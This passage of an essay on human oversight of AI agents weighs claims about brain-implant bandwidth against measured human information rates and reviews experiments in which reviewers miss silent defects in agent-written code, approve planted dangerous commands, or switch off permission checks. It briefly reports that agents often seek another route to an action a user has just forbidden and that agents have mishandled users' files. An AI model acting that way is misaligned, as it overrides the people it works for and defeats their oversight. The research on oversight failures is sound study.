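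*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, gives a more hopeful account of tools. It describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. It argues that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". If a tool makes it easier to check an answer than to accept it blindly, a tired person may check more often. This supports building better channels, because an interface can save time spent finding the right log or running a test. However, nearly all the guide's evidence on oversight predates agents that work on long tasks, so the size of the benefit for overseeing those agents is uncertain.

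More people can share the work, but it would take many of them. The guide cites a report that Stripe's coding agents produce more than 1,300 proposed software changes a week. If each took as long to check as the pharmacist's proposal, Stripe would need about 900 hours of review a week, or 22 people reviewing for 40 hours each. A perfect interface would reduce that to 16 people. Nobody could check software for 40 hours a week with undiminished attention, so both numbers would be higher in practice.

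### Input and output

Musk could accept nearly all of this, because he and Bostrom are partly addressing different questions. Bostrom asks whether getting more information into the brain would make people more intelligent. Musk mainly wants to get information out, so that machines know what people want. The millions of bits that enter through the eye don't make typing any faster, and people could express their wishes faster without becoming more intelligent.

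On output, Jiang distinguishes what a device can record from what a person means to say. A device that reads the brain's language areas picks up words people intend to speak, but also words they are reading silently, imagining or holding back. It may detect an action they are preparing but are about to cancel. Software that guesses well which signals count can save effort, but the person still has to select and confirm what is sent as a message, and more electrodes can produce more candidates to confirm. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first, especially for people who can't move or speak, and much smaller ones later, once the limit is how fast people can form and confirm their intentions.

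That is a reason to doubt Musk's thousandfold increase, but it doesn't rule it out. Jiang acknowledges that nobody knows how fast plans and meanings form in the brain. Zheng and Meister's estimate of about 10 bits per second comes from what people do with their ordinary bodies, so plans and meanings could form faster than that.

A confirmation step is hard to avoid in oversight. The pharmacist may be inclined to say yes on the first page and change her mind on the ninth. If the hospital's software treated her first inclination as approval, it would be fast, but it would record an approval she had not given.

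Musk and Bostrom do disagree when what a person wants depends on what she understands. The pharmacist can say in one short sentence that she wants her patients to be safe, but she has to check this rule to know whether she wants it.

### More approvals, the same errors

If understanding is the limit, a wider channel should speed up approvals without helping overseers catch more errors. Suppose the hospital gives the pharmacist a perfect interface and expects her to finish twice as many proposals because it can now move them through faster. She has 20.75 minutes for each proposal instead of 41.5, but each still takes 30 minutes of thinking. If she still catches 1.16 errors an hour, she now catches 40% of the errors instead of 80%. In an eight-hour day, the number she misses rises from about 2 to about 14, but the hospital's records would show only that approvals had doubled.

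If the channel were the limit, she would catch 2.31 errors an hour in the same conditions.

One small experiment comes close to the test with planted errors that could distinguish between these results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an AI agent had answered questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant used two interfaces. The ordinary one showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The improved one also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant evidence.

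With the improved interface, people who caught an error did so in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The reported figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the difference came from two correct answers they rejected when using the ordinary one. Counting the time spent on all the answers, they caught about 5% more errors an hour with the improved interface. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the improved interface and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

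This fits the prediction, but 12 people are too few to settle it, and the results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. The green ticks beside completed requirements may explain some of the false confidence, since they showed the agent's own claims, including the wrong ones. The improved interface reorganised information instead of delivering it faster, so the experiment is a better test of Engelbart's hopes than of Musk's. Still, well-organised evidence ought to help understanding more than speed does, and these reviewers missed 11 errors with each interface.

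## Measured rates of human perception, thought and action

A faster route out of the brain helps only if the brain has more to send. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) concludes that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. Its measurements span most of a century and include laboratory reaction tests, professional typing and memory championships.

They pick a task and ask how many different things a person could do in the next second that would change the result. Hitting a different key counts because it changes the typed text, but they treat hitting the same key slightly harder as noise. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce around 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Picking one possibility out of about 1,000 takes ten yes/no questions, so that second of typing carries about 10 bits.

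### The typist and the cube

An advanced typist copying a handwritten manuscript manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. Zheng and Meister count five characters to a word and one bit to a character:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English carries only about one bit per character, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because readers can guess many letters before seeing them. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random characters. Finger speed alone wouldn't explain the drop, although typists' fingers have also learned common sequences such as "the" and "ing".

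That figure is for an expert typist. According to The New York Times (2024), a Finnish team that analysed 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same formula.

Typing mixes perception with movement, so it can't show which of them is slower. Blindfolded speedcubing separates them. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 seconds looking and the rest solving. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits:

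65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds = 11.8 bits per second

Cherry had little to do with his hands during those 5.5 seconds, yet he took in information hardly faster than an expert types. His rate in the solving phase was about 9 bits per second. Zheng and Meister argue that if the hands seriously limited the rate, a champion would spend far more time moving than looking, but neither Cherry nor another competitor whose times they checked did so.

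If Cherry could have sent his solution straight from his brain instead of using his hands, he would have finished in 5.5 seconds, 2.3 times as fast. No output device could have saved him more time, because he would still have had to take in the cube. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the at least thousandfold gain Musk hopes for. The even split between taking in the cube and turning it may also partly reflect training, since competitors have every reason to practise the half they are slower at.

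A cuber has to memorise the cube as well as perceive it, so memory might be slowing him down. To check this, Zheng and Meister looked at contests that demand much longer recall. In one, players inspect a shuffled deck of cards and reproduce the order five minutes later. The record holder in 2018 inspected the deck for 12.74 seconds, a rate of about 18 bits per second. In another, players study pages of ones and zeros for five minutes and then have 15 minutes to write them down. The record is 1,467 digits, or 4.9 bits per second. Holding the information for minutes instead of seconds changes the rate by little more than a factor of two in either direction.

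Tasks that need little memory give similar results. When people press the key that matches whichever of two to ten lamps lights up, their reaction time rises steadily with the number of bits in the choice, which implies a rate of about 5 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach 1,000 actions a minute at the height of a battle, but they use only a few keys and often repeat an order, so a generous estimate of their rate is about 17 bits per second. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something, and 20 good yes/no questions can identify it among about a million possibilities, so the choice carries about 20 bits. If the player took a few seconds to choose, the rate was 10 bits per second or less.

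### The "Musk illusion"

Many people feel that they have far more going on in their heads than they can put into words. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". In their account, people do or think things one after another, but because they could choose any of about 1,000 things for the next second, it feels as if they could do them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes he used, and that a telephone would work just as well.

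The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who appears in the paper's acknowledgments, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a speed limit and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

Measurements of people using their ordinary bodies can't rule out a faster stream of thought, and Zheng and Meister can't explain what limits a whole person to about 10 bits per second. A single neuron can transmit that much, and a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons can make the kind of simple decision that psychologists study in monkeys. They estimate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons to run 5,000 fruit flies. If nobody knows which part of the brain holds people to one train of thought, we can't rule out a device that would relieve the limit, although an implant that only reads out the result of thinking would not.

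The prediction also allows for small improvements. An average typist produces 4 bits per second and a narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces 13, so most people could send text about three times as fast by talking, without any surgery. The pharmacist in the earlier example could dictate her 60-word reply in 22 seconds instead of typing it in 90, which would shorten her check from 41.5 minutes to 40.4.

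### Ten, thirteen or forty

The estimates that Zheng and Meister collected are less uniform than the headline figure suggests.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
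| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest rates are ten times the lowest, and they come from reading, speaking and recognising things, which resemble an overseer's work more than memorising cards does. If a person can read at 45 bits per second, 10 bits per second can't be a general limit.

The reading figure is probably too high, because it comes from the kind of eye-movement calculation described earlier rather than from timing readers. Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute gives 20 to 24 bits per second, depending on whether spaces count as characters, which is still twice the headline rate. But unlike typists, who must reproduce every character, readers can miss words without anyone noticing, so they could be absorbing text at a lower rate.

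The speech figure falls much further when it accounts for how well listeners can predict each word. "Protein" is a rare word and carries a lot of information by itself, but it carries little after "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy". Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was in a large collection of recorded English conversations, given up to 128 tokens of preceding talk (more than half a minute). Across nearly 55,000 uninterrupted stretches of 12 words, the average was about 4 bits per word and 13 bits per second, a third of the earlier estimate of 39 bits per second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) points out that the higher estimate measures information in the sounds of speech, while the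 lower one measures information in the words.

Bergey and DeDeo think 13 bits per second is more likely to be too high than too low, because people can use gestures and surroundings that the model never saw. It would be too low if the model predicts conversation better than people do, for instance when a listener's attention drifts. The figure is an average over casual talk, and the rate varied a good deal from one stretch to the next. They don't present it as the maximum rate at which speech can convey information.

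The estimate that people recognise objects at 40 bits per second comes from an experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most recognised two, and one person recognised three. If people choose from about 1,000 easily drawn nouns, each name carries 10 bits, and two names in half a second give that rate. *Vision* (2025), which traces the finding to the 1950s, gives the same number. But the calculation counts only the time the drawings were on screen and leaves out the time people needed to name what they saw. The result is a rate for a half-second burst, so it does not show how fast people can review documents.

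After these corrections, people seem to sustain between 5 and 25 bits per second for minutes at a time. Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two, so the difference from their headline figure is modest. Even the full 50 bits per second would be 20,000 times slower than the megabit per second that Musk forecast.

The corrected numbers support Musk's point that most people at a keyboard take in information much faster than they send it, since most people read about five times as fast as they type. Perception and movement are evenly matched for champions, professional typists and people who are talking, but not for the average office worker using a keyboard.

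### What the body does without thinking

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. With those included, he said, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate".

Sauerbrei is surely right about the body. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even if each of 14 groups of joints can take only 10 positions and the body updates them 10 times a second. But a pharmacist checking a drug rule is doing a conscious task, and for conscious tasks and memories Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight".

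People may absorb a great deal from what they see without being aware of it, and this may shape their later judgment. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted, but it only had to learn that lines fall within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about 2 bits of information. The example shows that a change in the brain can reflect very little information, but it is a poor guide to professional experience. An expert who feels uneasy about a proposal before she can say why is drawing on thousands of earlier cases, and nobody has measured how much information those cases contain.

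Angle largely accepts the low estimate, using a range of 10 to 50 bits per second. His agreement carries some weight because his company promises high data rates from its products, which gives him a commercial interest in disputing the estimate. He writes that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster, and that a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything the person wanted to do over a 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959.

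Angle defends fast implants on other grounds. The device has to record much more than it sends, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate of only a few characters. Jiang likewise argues that richer recordings can make implants for speech and movement more accurate, even if their output stays at tens of bits per second. Angle also argues that people want to experience the world and control their own bodies. He imagines a carnival game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and into the right hoop on seeing a dog. A paralysed player could win by sending the one-bit decision to a robot, but would miss the fun of aiming and throwing the ball.

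That argument is strong for patients. But an overseer needs an interface that helps her notice more errors, and a richer experience of the pharmacy software wouldn't obviously do that.

### One bit in 68 minutes

Angle jokes that Hamlet spent a whole soliloquy on a binary choice. The joke shows a serious problem with measuring an overseer's work in bits, because a bit count measures which option someone chose but not how hard it was to choose well.

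The pharmacist shows how large the difference can be. Suppose half of the proposals she reviews are wrong, and she rejects 80% of those but never rejects a good one. Mutual information, the measure Zheng and Meister use for typists, is how much her verdict reveals about whether a proposal is right. Here it is about 0.6 bits per verdict. At 41.5 minutes per verdict, she produces one bit of useful judgment every 68 minutes, about 40,000 times slower than the typist.

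To reach the verdict, she has to read thousands of words, search the logs, and recall what two drugs do to a failing kidney. Almost none of that work shows up in the answer, so she isn't working 40,000 times less hard. The finding that people act at 10 bits per second therefore can't by itself explain why her check takes 41.5 minutes. It could still contribute if the same limit applies to each of those steps, but nobody has measured them.

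Bergey and DeDeo acknowledge a similar gap in their method. "John threw out the trash" is easier to process than "John threw the trash out" because the related words are closer together, but the two sentences contain the same number of bits if they are equally likely in context. When a teacher has to tell a student that a failing grade is an F, the letter is so predictable that it carries hardly any information, but the teacher may hesitate and check again because a mistake would be serious. In much of oversight, most of the AI's proposals may be fine, and the overseer likewise spends her time checking that the expected answer is right.

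The same bits also convey more to someone who already knows more, as with the memes that Musk mentioned. The message "Same problem as the March rule" might take a colleague of the pharmacist a second to read and save her half an hour, but it would be useless to a new employee.

The measurements are good evidence about how much people can gain from faster output. They suggest that it can speed people up by only a small factor, because people don't form choices much faster than they can already express them. The measurements provide little evidence about how fast someone can understand a document, since a bit count doesn't measure understanding.

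### What implants have achieved

If thought is much faster than speech, people with implants might eventually communicate faster than people without them. Researchers have now tested implants on enough people to make the comparison.

Neuralink scores its users by having them select targets on a screen with a cursor they control by thought. According to SecurityLab's *Рекорд мозга* (2026), the company reported a new record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026. The score measures how quickly and accurately the user selects targets, not how fast the cursor moves. In one mode, the software works out the intended target from brain activity and immediately moves the cursor there, so the user doesn't steer.

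Cursor control through brain implants has improved steadily. In 2017, three people in a Stanford study achieved 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. By July 2024, Neuralink's first user had reached 9.51 with only 15% of his electrodes active, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* on the fan site ElonX. Able-bodied people typically score 8 to 10 with a mouse, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reported that several Neuralink users had exceeded that range, one of them passing 10 within his first week. The record is 13% above the top of that range.

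Some recent progress has made Neuralink's brain implant much more practical without making it a faster channel. Signals from individual neurons drift, so decoders lose accuracy and need retuning. Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings to find stable patterns. SecurityLab reports that some decoders then worked for weeks instead of days, and that some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

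Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare because the laboratories use different tasks and formulas. The task can change the score even for the same person and implant. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, tested a man paralysed by ALS. With his implant, he scored 2.90 bits per second on a grid of 196 small tiles and 1.67 on a grid of 36 larger ones. When he pointed with his eyes instead, he scored lower on the small tiles (0.80) than on the large ones (2.59).

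Cursor scores also can't be compared directly with the typist's 10 bits per second, because every target in the cursor task is equally likely, whereas the typist's rate already discounts letters that a reader could predict. Picking one of 26 equally likely letters takes 4.7 bits, so a person who spelled out English on a screen at the record cursor rate of 11.32 bits per second would produce about 2.4 letters a second. That is 29 words a minute, little more than half the speed of an average typist, though software that predicts words would help.

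Implants that decode attempted speech produce text faster. Card and colleagues placed 256 electrodes in the part of a man's brain that controls speech. He used the system at home, without researchers present, for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months and produced nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute. It allowed him to keep a full-time job. Before the implant, he managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through an expert interpreter, so it made him about eight times as fast.

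Other speech implants have been faster in shorter tests. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists one at 78 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary and another at 62 words a minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a trial in which people with paralysis typed by thought on an on-screen keyboard at up to 22 words a minute. The table converts all of these rates to bits with the typist's formula, ignoring errors.

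| Method | Words a minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, typing on a keyboard | up to 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Average typing on a computer | 51 | 4.3 |
| Speech implant, daily use at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 5.2 |
| Speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 13.3 |

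The fastest speech implant in the table runs at about half the speed of conversation, and even that comparison is too favorable because a word chosen from its small vocabulary conveys less information. Errors also reduce the useful rate. When Card and colleagues asked the man to repeat sentences from a screen, their latest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In everyday use, he rated 53% of his sentences as completely correct, corrected another 13% and marked 26% as mostly correct. He judged strictly, counting "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, and he often ran several sentences together, which created more chances for error.

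He also had to trade speed for accuracy. When he tried to speak aloud, the decoder got more than 99% of words right at 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed the words, which he found less tiring, he reached 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* announces a much higher rate for the company's implant, more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11. Researchers played sequences of tones to sheep, recorded activity in the part of the brain that processes sound, and used software to work out which tones they had played. *SONIC*, the preprint behind the announcement (Perkins et al., 2025), points out that the rate exceeds that of the linguistic information in human speech. But the experimenters chose the tones and the implant recorded the brain's response to them, so the rate doesn't measure how fast the sheep could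 express anything.

Paradromics assigned each letter a sequence of five tones, played the tones to a sheep, and recovered readable text from its brain activity. The demonstration shows that the device can carry text quickly when something puts the text into the brain at that speed. In an experiment on human output, the person has to produce the text. Paradromics cautions that the benchmark "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications".

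As of late 2026, nobody has communicated through an implant at well above ordinary human rates. Neuralink's cursor record is slightly above what most people do with a mouse, and decoded speech is well below ordinary speech. Zheng and Meister would expect this, but so would anyone who thinks the devices are still immature. The sheep experiment makes a better test possible. If a person practised for months with an implant that can carry 200 bits per second and still levelled off near 10 or 20, the limit would have to be in the person. If the rate kept rising, implants could provide the faster stream of thought that Musk hopes for.

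### Faster reading and listening

An ordinary screen or audio player can already deliver words faster than anyone can follow them. Researchers can therefore test, without surgery, how far they can speed up text or speech before people stop understanding it.

People seem unable to read much faster than normal without understanding less. Zheng and Meister cite evidence that speed readers can skim at up to 700 words a minute, roughly three times the ordinary rate, but with poorer comprehension, as the review by Rayner and colleagues would predict. Skimming is useful to someone who knows what she can safely skip, but a pharmacist reviewing an AI agent's proposal doesn't know in advance which paragraph leaves out a vital warning.

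Recorded speech makes it easier to control the pace. If a lecturer speaks at the recommended 160 words a minute, playing the recording at 1.5 times normal speed delivers 240 words a minute, double speed delivers 320, and 2.5 times delivers 400. The best listening rates that Brysbaert reports, from 200 to around 300 words a minute, are about 1.25 to 1.9 times the lecturer's pace. If the best rate is around 300, then 1.5 times normal speed is an improvement, double speed is slightly too fast, and 2.5 times is much too fast. The best rate for a long or technical recording is probably lower, because the 300-word figure comes from short passages.

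Listening at the speed that maximizes the amount absorbed per minute also means missing some of the material. That amount is the speed multiplied by the share the listener understands. At its peak, a further 1% increase in speed reduces that share by 1%, so comprehension must already be falling. A student who wants the gist of ten lectures may accept this, but the loss matters more to an overseer looking for one bad sentence.

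The pharmacist also has less to gain, because silent reading is already faster than a lecture. If she went from 240 words a minute to 300, she would read the proposal in 8 minutes instead of 10, and the whole check would take 39.5 minutes instead of 41.5. She could then finish 5% more checks in the same time, but if she caught 76% of the errors instead of 80%, she would catch no more errors per hour than before.

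## What goes wrong when people review the work of AI

To learn whether reviewers notice mistakes, which reading and typing speeds can't show, researchers have given people AI work with known errors and recorded what they did. Most of these experiments involve programming, where it is fairly easy to check whether the work is correct.

### Forty-three missed defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to do six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. The code had to pass some automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Each person received two correct functions, two with an error that made the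 checks fail, and two with a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but did not make the checks fail.

When the checks failed, people readily saw that something was wrong. But they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success.

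One of the tasks shows how this can happen to someone who is trying. The function had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code would not reveal the problem. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would miss it. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

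The researchers traced what each participant did, which makes it possible to say where each of the 43 reviews failed.

| What the participant did | Misses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 | 14% |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | 53% |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 | 12% |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | 12% |
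| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | 9% |

Very few people did nothing. Most checked the AI's work but didn't know what to check for. The code, the requirements and a panel for running tests were all within a click or two, so a faster connection to the computer probably wouldn't have changed the outcome.

The timings support this. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They spent 62% of that time not typing when they caught it, and 43% when they missed it. Multiplying these averages gives about 6.7 minutes of pauses in a successful review and 2.5 in a failed one, so pauses account for roughly four of the five extra minutes. The logs don't show whether people were thinking or reading during the pauses, and some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. Still, a faster keyboard would have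 sped up only the typing, which accounts for about one of the extra minutes.

Participants did much better once they knew they had been wrong. Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, with the same screen and keyboard. They made extra checks no more often than before, but more of the checks exposed the defect, and more people understood what they saw. One participant said the result made them suspect a trap, which is a reason for caution, because people at work don't usually know that someone has planted errors for them to find.

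The overall success rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund error in 75% of cases and the hardest defect in 8%. They had nothing at stake, and some said they would have checked important work more carefully.

### What developers read and what they skip

Professionals who use agents every day might do better than volunteers in a laboratory. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

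How much of the code the developers read depended on what it was for. One whose work fed into a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let the agent "run wild" when they only needed a prototype for a demonstration. Hardly anyone watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They put their effort into preparation instead, writing standing instructions, listing things the agent must never delete, agreeing on a plan with it and splitting the job into small pieces. The agent is less likely to misunderstand a small piece, and there is less to review.

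When the work came back, they relied on four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and lists of changed files for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

The silent defects in the laboratory study would get past the second shortcut every time, and probably the first and third as well. The fourth shows most clearly that a reviewer can read all of the code and still be unable to judge it. One developer released a feature in Go, a language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the lines "looked legit", yet he admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

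Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to the difficulty of reviewing agents' work, not to laziness. Agents produce too much for anyone to inspect fully, and an agent that fixes one problem may change something elsewhere, so several developers felt they had to review everything again after every fix. They also found the agent's code harder to follow than their own, and one compared it to reading someone else's handwriting.

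The developers interviewed also struggled to tell agents what they wanted, but they described the difficulty as one of composition, whereas Musk claims that people can't get their wishes out fast enough. The developers had to turn fragments of an idea into a coherent account while guessing which details the agent would need and which were obvious. One complained about having to do this in the 15 seconds or so it takes to write a prompt, and a device that wrote the prompt instantly would leave him even less time.

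Interviews record only what people remember and are willing to admit, and these developers mostly gave agents small jobs. With longer jobs, they would find it harder to skip monitoring and would have more code to skim at the end.

### Approving the fiftieth command

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command. This form of oversight requires the least output from the reviewer, who only has to answer yes or no, and it also has the highest failure rate.

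Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not have run anything harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when testers had already answered 50 or more requests.

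This steep decline is approval fatigue, but it explains little of the result. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have caught the command instead of 143, so fatigue within the session accounts for roughly 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Most testers were approving without reading, or reading without understanding, almost from the start. They may have brought the habit from other software.

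Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, because it was introducing an automatic reviewer to take over most of these decisions, and that reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't risking their own code. But real users don't seem very attentive either. They approve 97% of permission requests, though this proves little by itself because most requests are harmless. Their rejection of 39% of the agent's plans is more informative. Plans arrive less often and concern what the user wants done, so people seem willing to exercise judgment when a decision is worth the attention.

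People also tend to give agents broader approval over time. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Refusing doesn't always work either, because agents often look for another way to do what the user has just forbidden.

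*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking, instead of answering hundreds of requests in a session.

A faster interface would make each request quicker to answer, which might persuade some people to leave the checks on. But if the users in those 80 cases had seen a request and refused it as often as Anthropic's testers did, they would have prevented about 11 of the mishaps.

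### When the machine is usually right

Automation bias often begins as a reasonable way to save effort. If a tool is right 19 times in 20, 19 of every 20 checks find nothing. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described examining the AI's work at first, deciding that it was doing a good job, and then becoming "mindless."

Reviewers may go back to checking less carefully very soon after seeing an AI fail. In the experiment, when participants had just seen the agent visibly fail, they caught the next silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct function came between the failure and the defect, participants caught 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the drop fits older research on automation, which found that reliable performance makes operators monitor less.

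The bias doesn't depend on having too much to read. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali, et al., 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are short statements in code of what must be true of a function's result. Some engineers hope that people will review assertions instead of the whole program, because there is much less to read. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with one assertion, and half of the assertions were wrong.

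The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted about half of the errors. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. For example, one function had to return the numbers that two lists share, without repeats. A plausible but wrong assertion failed whenever the first list contained a shared number twice. The assertion is two lines long and takes seconds to read, but a person has to think of a repeated number to find the fault.

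Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. People were less accurate with bad explanations than with good ones, and more confident with bad explanations than with none. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the remaining mistakes could easily be harder to spot.

Another experiment varied the speed of the AI. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people looked down from a simulated drone on a poorly lit virtual reality scene. They had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target, while an AI marked it red for a target or blue for anything else. A fast AI marked each object immediately and was right 78% of the time, while a slow one took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

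| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People's overall accuracy, weighted by how often the AI was right | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 78% | 90% |

The last two rows are discouraging for human oversight. People raised the fast AI's accuracy by about one percentage point and lowered the slow AI's by nearly three. They were less likely to follow the slow AI when it was wrong, perhaps because they had formed an opinion before they saw its answer. That would be a reason to delay showing overseers the AI's answer. But the slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and reliability, and some participants may have responded before the AI's answer appeared.

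Participants also wore caps that recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings give the channel view some support, because people's brains seem to have registered information that their button presses didn't convey. When the fast AI was wrong, software that read the brain signals classified the object correctly 70% of the time, while the button presses were right half the time. Baker and colleagues then combined the recorded answers into simulated teams. Teams of eight scored 74% on button presses alone and 82% with the brain signals included.

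The gain is probably smaller in practice. No team worked together live, and the software selected the part of the session and the range of reaction times in which each person's brain signals were easiest to tell apart. Eight-person teams that worked with the slow AI reached 100% without brain signals. The task also tested recognition, whereas an overseer often has to work out that something is wrong before her brain can show any sign of it.

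People under time pressure rely more on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, the advice improved performance overall, but participants followed it more closely when they had a time limit, and wrong advice then appeared to do more harm. The experiment used a countdown, whereas hospital staff are usually under pressure because they have too many cases. If heavy caseloads have the same effect, a hospital that gave a pharmacist a faster interface for reviewing an AI agent's work and then raised her quota would make her more likely to agree with the agent.

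### Bainbridge's ironies

All these experiments took place within a few hours, but Lisanne Bainbridge warned about what happens with automation over years. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft, she pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator is usually left to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

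People are badly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over from it. Even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. The skills needed to take over fade without use, yet the operator handles only the abnormal cases, which demand more skill than the old job did. Bainbridge also noted that if a computer considers more factors than a person can, and decides faster, nobody can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

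Later experiments confirmed much of this. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarises them as showing that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but that operators know less about what is going on and cope worse when the automation fails.

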